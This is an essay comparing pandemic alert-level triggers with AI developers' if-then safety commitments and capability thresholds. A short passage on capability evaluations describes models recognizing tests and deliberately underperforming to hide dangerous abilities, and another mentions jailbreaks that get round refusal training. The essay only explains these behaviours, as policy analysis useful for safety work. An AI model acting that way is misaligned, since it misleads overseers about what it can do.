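# Pandemic alert levels as evidence on trigger-based AI safety commitments

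## How COVID alert levels and AI safety policies tie actions to thresholds

A trigger-based commitment is an advance promise to take a stated action if a stated condition comes true. For example, a mayor might announce that the town will close indoor dining if infections pass a certain rate, or an AI developer might publish a plan to tighten security around any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. People who work on AI usually call these promises if-then commitments. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments tied restrictions to numbered or coloured alert levels, and some set in advance the numbers that would move a place from one level to the next. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have written similar policies, mostly about abilities their models did not yet have. The pandemic systems have ended, so they provide a record of what happens to such promises when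 the condition comes true and the promised action is painful to take.

The main reason to make such a promise is that deciding months ahead reduces the pressure on whoever has to decide. Closing restaurants costs their owners money and holding back a finished model costs its developer revenue, so anyone who waits until the day to decide will face pressure from those who stand to lose. Publishing the condition also lets outsiders look up the infection rate or read the test results and check whether the promised action followed.

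Conditional commitments also let people who disagree about the future of AI sign the same document. Painter (2025) made this point in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, as policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Someone who thinks such abilities are decades away or imaginary commits to little more than testing. Painter also reported that the policies had brought staff and attention to security and safety teams, because company leaders could now see that missing safeguards might one day delay the next model. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, called the same effect an "internal forcing function" when it looked back on its first policy. It had also hoped that rivals would copy the idea, and two did within months.

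However, people who write a commitment in advance know less than those who later have to keep it. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such commitments in 2023 and later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that binding commitments had been harder to get right than he had thought. In his account, a badly chosen commitment diverts staff from more useful safety work and tempts them to meet its literal terms while neglecting its purpose. He also acknowledged the opposite concern, that a vague policy lets a company rationalize whatever it already wanted to do. Karnofsky was defending a looser policy he had helped write, but the trade-off is real, and health officials faced it too.

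### Alert-level systems

An alert-level system is a ranked set of levels, each with a description of risk and a set of recommended or required measures. Such scales were already common for storms and terrorist threats, but governments first used them widely in public health during COVID-19, according to *COVID-19 alert level systems* (Rohan, Bochner and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on interviews with 18 officials who had helped design or run the systems of California, New Zealand, the Philippines, the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ireland, Samoa and Bahrain also had systems. Typically, health agencies collected data on the epidemic, and the level rose with the risk. Higher levels brought more and stricter measures, which loosened as the risk fell. Seven of the eight jurisdictions had to build their systems during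 the emergency. The officials generally thought the levels useful for telling the public how bad things were and what to do. None of the eight jurisdictions formally evaluated its system, so this evidence is the opinion of people who worked on the systems, not a measurement of infections prevented.

An alert-level system contains a trigger-based commitment only if the government states beforehand what will move a place between levels. California did so with a formula that assigned each county a level. New Zealand's Cabinet considered numerical thresholds but chose written descriptions instead, although people often cite the country as a case of preset numerical triggers.

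### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published document linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Its central element is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Developers run capability evaluations, which are tests or studies of a model, to judge whether the model has reached that level. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting a model's development.

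Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, began as a ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of safeguards such as ASL-3. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI policy research group, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer makes that promise unconditionally. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four "capability or usage thresholds". They cover:

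- AI that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- AI that could stand in for the few experts able to devise new ones
- AI systems in sensitive positions that could commit sabotage
- AI that could automate research or dramatically speed it up

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, the measures it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to taking alone. It now uses the term ASL only for safeguards on existing models.

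OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the 2025 version, a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at Critical could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while a Critical model is still in development.

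Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes each one as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. The April 2026 version also has a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. For the critical levels, the company also sets "alert thresholds", which flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Nearly all the thresholds at these three developers are written in words rather than numbers, which makes them closer in form to New Zealand's levels than to California's formula. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis.

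### Karnofsky's worked example

Karnofsky gave the fullest early account of the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He took the term from an earlier paper, and three companies already had detailed policies. But he wanted an example free of the commercial and legal aims that can influence a company's document.

The danger in his example is an AI model that could serve as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it to kill, so a model that supplied it to anyone would greatly increase the number of people able to attack. Users can already "jailbreak" models by finding patterns of dialogue that get round their training to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can undo that training altogether.

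Karnofsky calls the "if" a tripwire. The tripwire is an AI model's ability to coach a malicious person until that person has a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures someone who has a college education but no deep expertise, and who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, and for comparison cites an estimate of 7–13 million excess deaths from COVID-19.

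The "then" covers both release and storage. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both must neither release nor keep the model. In practice, he added, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

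It is hard to test whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give one group of novices the model and a control group only search engines and textbooks, then see who managed to make and release the weapon. Karnofsky instead considers laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, trials in which a human expert plays the part of the model, and questions in biology and chemistry, which are the cheapest and most common tests. A model that fails the cheaper tests is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but one that passes may still fall well short. He therefore suggests a buffer, with the safeguards required once tests suggest a model is near the tripwire.

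He was less hopeful about enforcement. Boards and outside auditors could oversee the first commitments, with industry standards and then regulation to follow over the next few years. He did not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also allowed for an escape clause that would let a developer drop its safeguards, without breaking its commitment, if a rival that ignores such limits was close to building more capable models.

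### The six working parts

Karnofsky's example contains nearly everything a trigger-based commitment needs to work. Such a commitment has six parts, and a flaw in one can make it fail even if the others are sound.

The indicator is the quantity compared with the threshold. Governments wanted to know how many people had the virus, but tests missed many infections, so several tracked deaths or intensive-care bed use instead. AI developers use a model's score on biology questions as a stand-in for how much it could help a novice.

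The threshold is the value or description at which the promised action is required. California's officials had to choose cut-offs for its levels, and one of them admitted to Rohan and colleagues that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI uses a written description for its High threshold in biology, which METR reproduces. A model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

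The next step is the decision, in which somebody judges whether the indicator has crossed the threshold and, if so, orders the action. An automatic trigger removes this step, because the action takes effect when the threshold is crossed. In all eight pandemic systems, technical staff made recommendations and political or policy officials made the final decisions. One official recalled that the government sometimes did more than its advisers proposed and sometimes less. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide without a clear reading. Based on tests and expert opinion on Astra, then an unreleased model, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

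The response is the promised action. South African officials advised distancing to people who lived six to a tin shack and could not follow the advice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's response for Astra included monitoring every use of the model with tools.

Revision is a change to the rule itself, such as a new threshold, indicator or required action. New Zealand briefly added a level 2.5 and abandoned it after the public and businesses complained that it was confusing. Google DeepMind revised its framework when it added Tracked Capability Levels.

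Enforcement means the consequences of breaking a promise, from embarrassment to legal penalties, and it works badly when outsiders cannot see what happened. South Africa's government at first kept a ministerial committee's advice secret, so the public could not compare it with what the cabinet did. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review will not assess whether the results were safe.

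### Override and revision

An override is a decision not to follow a rule in one case while leaving the rule in place. When it is made, it can look exactly like a revision of the rule.

Suppose the council of a town of 50,000 people has promised to close indoor dining when the case rate passes 100 new confirmed infections per 100,000 people over seven days, and to reopen it when the rate falls back below 100. One Monday the week's count is 52 infections, a rate of 104, but 30 of the 52 are inmates of the local prison. Closing restaurants would do nothing for the prison, so the mayor overrides the rule for the week, leaving restaurants open and publishing the reason. The threshold is still 100, so if the rate is 104 again the following week because the virus has spread through the town, the restaurants must close. If the council instead revises the rule that Monday by raising the threshold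 to 150, the restaurants also stay open, but they don't have to close the following week if the rate is 104, or even 140.

The mayor would have needed neither if the rule had given a health officer two days to review each week's figure and exclude prison outbreaks. Adjudication is a set procedure for reviewing the level a formula produces before that level takes effect, and it is part of the rule. California had such a procedure, partly because test positivity, the share of COVID tests that come back positive, could exaggerate the risk in thinly populated rural areas.

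An override can be justified. The council wrote its rule without thinking of the prison, and a mayor who followed it anyway would have put restaurant staff out of work for no benefit. A mayor can also override the rule to be more cautious, for example by keeping dining rooms closed at a rate of 80 because the hospital is full. Whether an override is justified depends largely on whether the reason relates to the rule's purpose and on how often the mayor needs one. A mayor who finds a new excuse every week for two months has dropped the rule without admitting it. Revisions can also have good or bad reasons. The council might raise its threshold because vaccines have made infection less dangerous, or because restaurant owners complained. But a revision is easier to overlook afterwards, because anyone who checks the town's conduct against the new threshold will find full compliance.

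On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month limit. It defended the delay by saying that the extra time had produced better tests, and in October 2024 it lengthened the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible, but under the new limit, finishing three or even eighty days after the old deadline would no longer break the rule.

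Google DeepMind's framework allows something similar. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level, the company's response may include updating the alert threshold. The company can then follow its own rule by changing the threshold without adding a safeguard.

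## What the triggers measure, and how the measures fail

Officials in all eight jurisdictions told Rohan and colleagues that they had struggled to get the data they needed for their alert levels. Early in the pandemic, laboratories could not run enough tests, and later many infected people never appeared in the records. Some added that their governments had not made clear what the levels were meant to achieve, which made it hard to know what data to use.

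### Four pandemic indicators

The most familiar indicator was the case rate. It counts only people who catch the virus, take a test and have the result reported, so it can fall because the virus is receding or because a testing site has closed. Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, gives some warning of undercounting, because when it is high, health workers are probably testing mainly people who are already ill and missing many other infections. But positivity also depends on who comes forward, and it will be too high if laboratories report positive results more reliably than negative ones.

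Hospital admissions depend less on public testing, because hospitals commonly tested all their patients. The count therefore includes people who were admitted for something else, such as a broken leg, and happened to be infected. US hospital data did not separate these patients from people admitted because of COVID-19, according to *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022), an evidence summary from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Many rural counties have no hospital, so the CDC calculated admissions for groups of counties that share hospitals.

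Intensive-care occupancy is the share of intensive-care beds that COVID patients fill. It comes closest to what officials most feared, a hospital with no room for the critically ill. But it also changes with how long patients stay and how many nurses are available to staff the beds. The CDC considered and rejected it for its 2022 system because it rises late, rural hospitals supplied limited data, and a few patients can swing the percentage in a small unit.

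In *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023) measured how early or late each indicator moves relative to hospital admissions in each US state. They shifted one series against the other, day by day, to find the shift at which the two matched best. The table gives their results for April 2022 to March 2023.

| Indicator | Timing compared with hospital admissions | Main distortions |
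|---|---|---|
| Test positivity | 4 days earlier | Who gets tested; unreported negative results |
| Case rate | 1 day earlier | Number of tests; home tests; slow reporting |
| Hospital admissions | Same day | Patients admitted for other reasons; patients from other counties |
| Intensive-care occupancy | 4 days later | Length of stay; staffing; small numbers of beds |

Deaths lagged admissions by 8 days when the researchers used the date on the death certificate, and by 21 days in the counts that states sent to the CDC. All these lags would have been at least as long for anyone using the data at the time, because the researchers worked from records that hospitals and laboratories had since completed.

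### Delay

When a city closes its bars, some people infected there the week before have not yet been admitted to hospital. Austin, Texas, moved to red, its strictest level, on 23 December 2020. The number of COVID patients in intensive care kept rising for another 20 days and peaked just below the local capacity of 200 beds.

Austin used hospital admissions as its indicator. Yang, Sürer and colleagues, who had designed the city's system, report in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021) that a trigger based on intensive care would probably have been worse. France reserved its highest alert level for regions where weekly infections exceeded 250 per 100,000 people and COVID patients filled at least 60 percent of intensive-care capacity. Yang and colleagues applied the intensive-care part of that rule to a simulated Austin with 331 intensive-care beds,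 so the strictest measures began when COVID patients filled 199 of them.

The French trigger left 132 beds free, but patients still outnumbered beds in 38 percent of the simulated epidemics, compared with 2.7 percent under the researchers' admissions-based rule. Triggering later also meant longer restrictions on businesses, because a larger outbreak takes longer to bring down. The median time under the strictest measures was 39 days with the French rule and 14 with the researchers' rule. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' rule, because they tuned its thresholds to Austin but left the French ones unchanged. An intensive-care trigger set well below 60 percent would have reacted sooner.

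A trigger can also be too cautious. The team tested a rule based on case rates from the Harvard Global Health Institute. Under that rule, the simulated hospitals never ran out of intensive-care beds, but the city spent a median of 42 days at the strictest level.

### Dependence on testing

If a city halves its testing while the epidemic stays the same, its reported case rate will fall. Its test positivity will probably rise, because the people who still get tested are more likely to be ill. A government that watches both indicators may then see one improve and the other worsen.

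Scobie and colleagues calculated ratios that give the size of this effect in the United States. Each weekly hospital admission per 100,000 people corresponded to about 0.49 percentage points of test positivity between October 2020 and March 2022, and to 1.37 points over the following year. At those ratios, a positivity of 10 percent would have meant about 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 people in the earlier period and about 7 in the later one. A county that kept a 10 percent trigger throughout would therefore have imposed restrictions in the later period at around a third of the admission rate that triggered them in the earlier one.

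The researchers linked the change to falling test numbers, and possibly to laboratories that had stopped reporting all their negative results. In a separate network of laboratories that had long tracked other respiratory viruses, the ratio rose less, from 0.48 to 1.02. Recorded cases per admission fell from 18 to 15.5, presumably because so many people were testing at home or not at all. Infections had become milder by then, which should have raised that figure.

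Some governments tried to correct for this. California's formula, for example, adjusted case rates for the volume of testing. In New York City, officials argued over two positivity figures.

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a harder version of the problem when it rated 237 countries and territories every week from May 2021 to June 2022, because some of them tested very little and some reported nothing. McMenamin, Kolmer and colleagues (2023), in *WHO Global Situational Alert System*, describe how the organization dealt with this. An algorithm first predicted deaths per million over the next five weeks from reported cases and deaths, correcting for unrecorded deaths. Staff then considered other evidence, such as crowded hospitals, armed conflict or a coming mass gathering, and gave less weight to information they trusted less. They could overrule the resulting recommendation if they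 recorded their reasons.

In a typical week, reported cases and deaths alone would have missed 44 percent of the serious alerts. But the team used the WHO's own final ratings as the benchmark, and staff usually chose the higher level when they disagreed. The figure therefore measures how much the extra information changed the ratings, and only partly whether it improved them. In some countries, the researchers could compare the alerts with hospital data, and most of the alerts looked valid and timely, but those countries were not a representative sample. Many European countries received an alert more than two months before their reported cases peaked, while many African countries had two weeks' warning or less.

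### Drift

Even a prompt and accurate indicator can change in meaning. In early 2021 few people had any immunity to the virus. A year later most Americans had been vaccinated or infected, and the dominant variant, Omicron, caused less severe disease. Scobie and colleagues found that from April 2022 a given rate of hospital admissions went with about half as many occupied intensive-care beds as before, and fewer than half as many deaths.

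The CDC responded by changing its indicators. Since September 2020 it had rated the spread of the virus in each county by case rate and test positivity, and had used the ratings in its advice on masks. In February 2022 it introduced Community Levels, which emphasized severe illness and pressure on hospitals. It dropped test positivity because so many people were testing at home. The new system set the level by the worse of two indicators, new admissions and the share of all hospital beds occupied by COVID patients.

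A county with fewer than 200 new cases per 100,000 people in a week was rated low if it had fewer than 10 weekly admissions per 100,000, medium from 10, and high from 20. The cut-offs for beds were 10 and 15 percent. A county with 200 or more cases was rated at least medium, and high from 10 admissions or 10 percent of beds. So a county with 12 admissions was rated medium if it had 150 cases and high if it had 250.

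CDC staff chose these numbers by testing combinations against data from March 2021 to January 2022. They compared pairs of counties at different levels and measured how often the county at the higher level was worse off three weeks later. Guessing would score 0.5. For hospital and intensive-care outcomes, the old ratings averaged between 0.65 and 0.69, and early versions of the new ones averaged between 0.71 and 0.80. For deaths, the improvement was small, from about 0.61 to 0.64.

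The new thresholds were still fixed numbers and could also go out of date. *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic* (Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield, 2023) examined how well such thresholds predicted, three weeks ahead, whether an area would have more than one COVID death per 100,000 people in a week. One simple rule classified a state as high-risk when it had at least 5 weekly admissions per 100,000. In three of the six quarters studied, this was the best of the admissions cut-offs compared, with an accuracy above 90 percent. In the second and third quarters of 2022, it was the worst, with an accuracy below 50 percent. Admissions had risen again that summer, but deaths stayed lower than in earlier waves, so the rule repeatedly produced false alarms.

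The researchers proposed recalculating the threshold every week. Their method fits a statistical model to the most recent weeks for which the later deaths are known, relating admissions and other indicators to those deaths. It then applies the model to the current week's figures to estimate the probability that deaths will be high three weeks later.

Officials must still decide what probability is high enough to act on, and that depends on how bad they think missing a dangerous week is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is *w* times as bad, they should act when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + *w*). This threshold is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad, and one third if a miss is twice as bad.

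In data from January to September 2022, the adaptive rules were right for 77 to 83 percent of the population-weighted state-weeks, compared with 45 to 68 percent for the fixed thresholds that had looked best in 2021. The best adaptive rules beat the CDC's Community Levels by about 12 percentage points for states and 6 for counties. One of them used only hospital admissions and whether deaths were already high, so more data didn't necessarily help.

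A government that adopted such a rule would commit to a method instead of a number. Because officials would publish the procedure beforehand, people would have less reason to suspect them of moving the threshold to suit themselves. But residents could no longer look up in January the number that would close their restaurants in June. The method also uses only data on deaths that have already happened. Bilinski and colleagues acknowledged that if an unusually lethal variant appeared abroad, it might be better to act before the local data changed.

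An official interviewed by Rohan and colleagues said that Singapore's criteria covered how easily the disease spread and how severe it was, but not whether hospitals could cope or what treatments were available. The alert level stayed at orange for about two years, until enough people had immunity to change the assessment. Officials had also been reluctant to raise it to red because they feared alarming the public.

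### Manipulation

Malay Mail (2021) reported that Italy's regions sent daily figures to the national government, which used them to decide each region's restrictions. The people supplying the numbers therefore worked for regional governments that would face tighter restrictions if the numbers were bad.

On 30 March 2021, police put three people who worked for Sicily's regional government under house arrest on suspicion of falsifying the region's COVID figures. Prosecutors alleged that from November to March, about six officials had spread cases and deaths over several days to avoid spikes in the daily reports, according to AP. Investigators said the aim was to keep Sicily out of the "red zone", the strictest category. Tp24's *Sicilian health chief probed over 'altered' COVID data* (2021) reported that the inquiry began with false data from a single laboratory and also covered the number of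 tests. In an intercepted call, the region's health chief, Ruggero Razza, told an official to "spread out a little" some deaths from three days earlier.

Razza resigned but denied giving false information, and insisted that the region had reported every case and death. According to Il Globo, police said there was not yet serious evidence against him. Sicily's governor noted that the region had asked for red-zone restrictions when its figures would have allowed milder ones, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid them. The accusations were made at the start of an investigation and were not court findings. Still, the alleged scheme shows that someone could influence a trigger just by reporting deaths on a later day, without hiding any permanently.

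A weekly total is harder to influence in this way than a daily one, because moving a death from Monday to Wednesday doesn't change the total. But a longer period also makes the indicator slower to show a real surge.

### How to derive a threshold

Officials often picked thresholds by expert judgement, and few explained why they chose those numbers. Yang and colleagues instead calculated Austin's thresholds from two goals the city's leaders had agreed on, keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed and spending as little time as possible under costly restrictions.

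The city had four stages. The researchers gave a day in blue, the mildest, a cost of 1, and made each stricter stage ten times as expensive, so that a day in yellow cost 10, a day in orange 100 and a day in red 1,000. They then looked for the thresholds that would solve this problem:

The objective is to minimize the expected total cost of all the days in the coming year, with at least a 95 percent probability of staying within 331 intensive-care beds throughout.

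To do this, they built a model of how the virus spread in Austin, based on the city's hospital data. In a population with no immunity, each infected person would pass the virus to an average of 2.29 others in the blue stage, 1.45 in orange and 1.02 in red. The model moved the city up a stage when the seven-day average of daily admissions passed a threshold and down when it fell below it, and kept the city in each stage for at least two weeks. The team ran 300 simulated epidemics to find the cheapest thresholds that met the condition, then checked them on 300 new ones.

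The calculated thresholds were 10 daily admissions for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. Orange starts early because a long spell of moderate restrictions costs less, on this scale, than even a short lockdown. When the researchers allowed only yellow and red, the median time in red rose from 14 days to 65. When they set the thresholds to protect the city's 1,500 hospital beds for COVID patients as a whole, instead of its intensive-care beds, the red threshold rose to 200 daily admissions and intensive care overflowed in 20 percent of the simulations. A careful calculation can therefore still give a dangerous threshold if it is set up to protect the wrong resource.

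In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. The team reran the calculation and concluded that orange and red should start earlier. A drop in capacity is a much better reason to revise a threshold than complaints from restaurant owners, and anyone could check the revision by putting the new capacity into the model. However, the city feared undermining public trust, so it didn't announce the change until admissions began to rise. Until then, the public thresholds were ones that the city's own advisers considered too high.

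Austin's intensive-care units barely stayed within capacity that winter. The city spent 48 days in red, compared with a median of 14 in the original forecast, which had assumed 331 beds. By March 2021, its county had recorded 73 COVID deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. The researchers took this as a sign that the alert system had helped, but places within Texas differed in many other ways, so the alert levels may explain little of the gap.

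The calculation also rests on human judgments that a 5 percent risk of overflow was acceptable and that a day in red was ten times as bad as a day in orange. It also assumes that people would follow the rules as well as they had before. Deriving a threshold lets critics see these choices and argue about them. Critics of the CDC's thresholds had less to examine. *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations*, which describes a method for predicting when hospitals will exceed a stated capacity, points out that the Community Levels had no explicit link to that outcome.

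### Capability evaluations

AI developers face a different measurement problem. They can't directly test how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so they rely on substitutes, as in Karnofsky's example.

Anthropic had hoped to use a model crossing one of its thresholds as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biological risk as its example.

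Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily. Low scores would be reassuring, but the company says it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. It can't make a strong argument that the risk is high either, because someone who can get correct answers about laboratory work may still fail at the bench. A test that every new model passes, which researchers call saturated, can't show which models would help that person succeed.

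A wet-lab trial can address this more directly. People handle real biological materials, and researchers compare those who have help from a model with those who don't. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind but described the results as ambiguous too, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Suppose a trial takes nine months and the developer releases a stronger model every four months. Two newer models are already in use when the results arrive. If the trial found that the old model helped novices a great deal, the result is still useful, because the newer models probably help at least as much. But a finding of little effect is almost no evidence about the newer models, so results that would justify weaker safeguards go out of date much faster than results that would justify stronger ones.

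Austin had a delay as well, but its officials saw new admissions every day and could estimate how fast the epidemic was growing, so they could set the threshold low enough to compensate. AI developers can also leave a margin, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. But to choose its size, they need to know how quickly the dangerous ability is growing, and they can no longer measure that with saturated tests.

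Anthropic published no test scores or trial figures with this account, and the ambiguity suited its argument because it was explaining why it had loosened its policy. On the other hand, a company gains little by admitting that it can't show its products are low-risk. The account is also consistent with what happened later at OpenAI, which could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.

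Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards anyway, as a precaution. The rule from Bilinski and colleagues helps explain why this was reasonable. If failing to protect a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as protecting a harmless one, a developer should apply safeguards once it thinks the chance of danger is above 10 percent. For a weapon that could kill millions, the ratio is surely much higher than nine. But Anthropic also said that the cost of these safeguards to the company was reasonable, and that this might not be true at higher levels. As safeguards become more expensive, a developer has more reason to demand clear evidence before applying them.

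Models can also suspect that they are being tested, and sometimes say so during the test. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a task that would reveal a dangerous ability. It cannot fake an ability it lacks, so a high score is still good evidence that it can do what the test requires. But a low score is now weaker evidence that it can't, so the developer would have to show that the model was performing as well as it could, for instance by training it to do its best on similar tasks and testing it again.

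Developers have an interest in the result too. Most run their own evaluations, and they would bear the cost of any delay or extra security, much as Sicily would have borne the cost of a lockdown. They could get a convenient answer without falsifying anything, because a team that spends two days trying to get the best performance out of a model will usually find less capability than one that spends two months.

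### Harm under way and potential harm

Pandemic indicators measured harm that was already happening, or infections that would soon lead to it. This made them inherently late, but it also let people check them. CDC staff could see whether hospitals were full three weeks later in the counties they had rated high, and Bilinski and colleagues could correct a threshold each week by using new deaths to see where it had gone wrong.

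A capability evaluation estimates harm that has not happened and may never happen. Its great advantage is that a developer can act on it before releasing a model, in time to prevent the first attack. Waiting to count victims would make no sense if a single attack could kill millions. But the developer has no record of past attacks to check its test scores against, and it never will if its safeguards work. If nobody uses the model to make a weapon, the safeguards may have held, the model may never have been capable enough, or nobody may have tried. AI that speeds up research is a partial exception, since a company can observe some of the effect in its own work.

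For the same reason, nobody can yet derive a threshold for biological risk the way Yang and colleagues did for Austin. They knew roughly how many beds the city had, how many infected people would need one, and how much each stage slowed the virus. A developer would need to know how a given test score changes the number of people able to make a weapon, how many of them would try, and how many of those its safeguards would stop. It could put guesses into a formula, which would at least let critics see where the guesses were, but the resulting threshold would be no more reliable than those guesses.

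It is also harder to persuade others to act on an estimate. Austin's leaders could show residents a public chart of hospital admissions, and almost everyone agreed that the hospitals must not overflow. Anthropic could act on its doubts by protecting its own models, but found that those doubts made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

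## California's tiers: a formula that set restrictions

From 30 August 2020 to 15 June 2021, California's Blueprint for a Safer Economy assigned each of the state's 58 counties one of four colours, and the colour determined which businesses could open. The state published the formula, the cut-offs and the restrictions for each colour, and did the calculation every week.

### How a county got its colour

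The formula used two indicators, the case rate and test positivity, both measured over seven days. The case rate was the average number of new cases a day per 100,000 residents, so a rate of 7 meant 49 new cases per 100,000 a week. The state left prisoners out of both indicators so that a prison outbreak could not close local restaurants. The table combines the original cut-offs, from an archived page by the State of California (2020), with the dining rules in the California Department of Public Health's *California’s Color-Coded County Tier System* (2021).

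| Tier | Daily cases per 100,000 | Test positivity | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple (widespread) | More than 7 | More than 8% | Outdoors only |
| Red (substantial) | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8% | Indoors at 25% of capacity, up to 100 people |
| Orange (moderate) | 1 to 3.9 | 2 to 4.9% | Indoors at 50% of capacity, up to 200 people |
| Yellow (minimal) | Less than 1 | Less than 2% | Indoors at 50% of capacity |

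The California Department of Public Health checked the figures each Monday, announced any changes on Tuesday and put them into effect on Wednesday. Under the final version of the rules, given in its *Blueprint for a Safer Economy*, a county could move to a looser tier only after three weeks in its current one, and only if it had met the looser tier's cut-offs for two weeks in a row. It could move only one tier at a time, however good its numbers were.

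A county could move back to a stricter tier after two consecutive weeks of worse figures. Requiring a second week protected businesses from a single bad reading but slowed the system. Test results arrived late, so each Monday's figures covered a week that had ended nine days earlier. A county that first exceeded a limit in the week beginning 2 May 2021 would not have changed tier until 26 May.

From October 2020, counties with more than 106,000 people also had to meet a health equity metric before they could loosen restrictions. The metric was test positivity in the most disadvantaged quarter of a county's neighbourhoods, ranked by an index of income, housing, education and similar conditions. According to the California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint For a Safer Economy*, such neighbourhoods had 24 percent of California's population but 40 percent of its cases. To enter the red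 tier, a county needed positivity in these neighbourhoods to be no higher than 8 percent. The limit was 5.2 percent for orange and 2.2 percent for yellow.

The metric could also help a county reopen sooner. A purple county whose case rate was too high for red, but steady or falling, could still move to red once positivity had been below 5 percent for two weeks, both countywide and in the disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Poor results on the metric could delay a county's reopening but never put it in a stricter tier.

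### Correcting for the amount of testing

To avoid rewarding counties for testing less, California multiplied each large county's case rate by a factor that depended on *t*, the county's daily tests per 100,000 residents, and *m*, the median of that rate across all counties:

- If *t* is above *m*, the factor is 1 − 0.5 × (*t* − *m*)/*m*, but never less than 0.5.
- If *t* is below *m*, the factor is 1 − 0.4 × (*t* − *m*)/*m*, which reaches 1.4 for a county that does no testing.

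The state exempted counties with fewer than 106,000 people because their testing figures fluctuated too much. It also did not apply the increase to low-testing counties with positivity under 3.5 percent, since they were probably not missing many infections.

Suppose a large county has 12 new cases a day per 100,000 residents, tests at 1.5 times the median and has test positivity below 8 percent. The formula multiplies its case rate by 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, which gives an adjusted rate of 9. Under the original limit of 7, the county is in the purple tier and its restaurants can serve only outdoors. Under the limit of 10 that California adopted in March 2021, it is in the red tier and its restaurants can open indoors at a quarter of capacity.

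At first, this correction only lowered the rates of counties that tested a lot. In September 2020 the state also began raising the rates of counties that tested too little, and San Diego County's went from 6.9 to 7.9, above the limit for the purple tier. The county objected that the state's data left out several testing sites. CBS 8, a local television station, reported that the state agreed not to penalize San Diego while the two sides sorted out the figures.

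By November San Diego was testing more than the median and needed the correction to stay out of purple. The largest possible reduction was then 40 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rising coronavirus case rate puts San Diego County at risk* (2020). With that limit, the county in the worked example would have had an adjusted rate of 9.6. The state later raised the limit to 50 percent so that counties would not hesitate to test more. This also made it easier for high-testing counties to reopen.

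Because the state recalculated the median testing rate every week, testing elsewhere could change a county's colour. Under the final formula, a county with 8 cases a day that tested 25 percent more than the median had an adjusted rate of 7. If other counties caught up with its testing, its adjusted rate returned to 8, even if its own cases and testing stayed the same.

### Where officials used judgement

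Before moving a county back, the health department reviewed its most recent ten days of data, including hospital figures. The department could keep the county in its tier if it found "objective signs of stability or improvement", but the rules set no numerical threshold for them.

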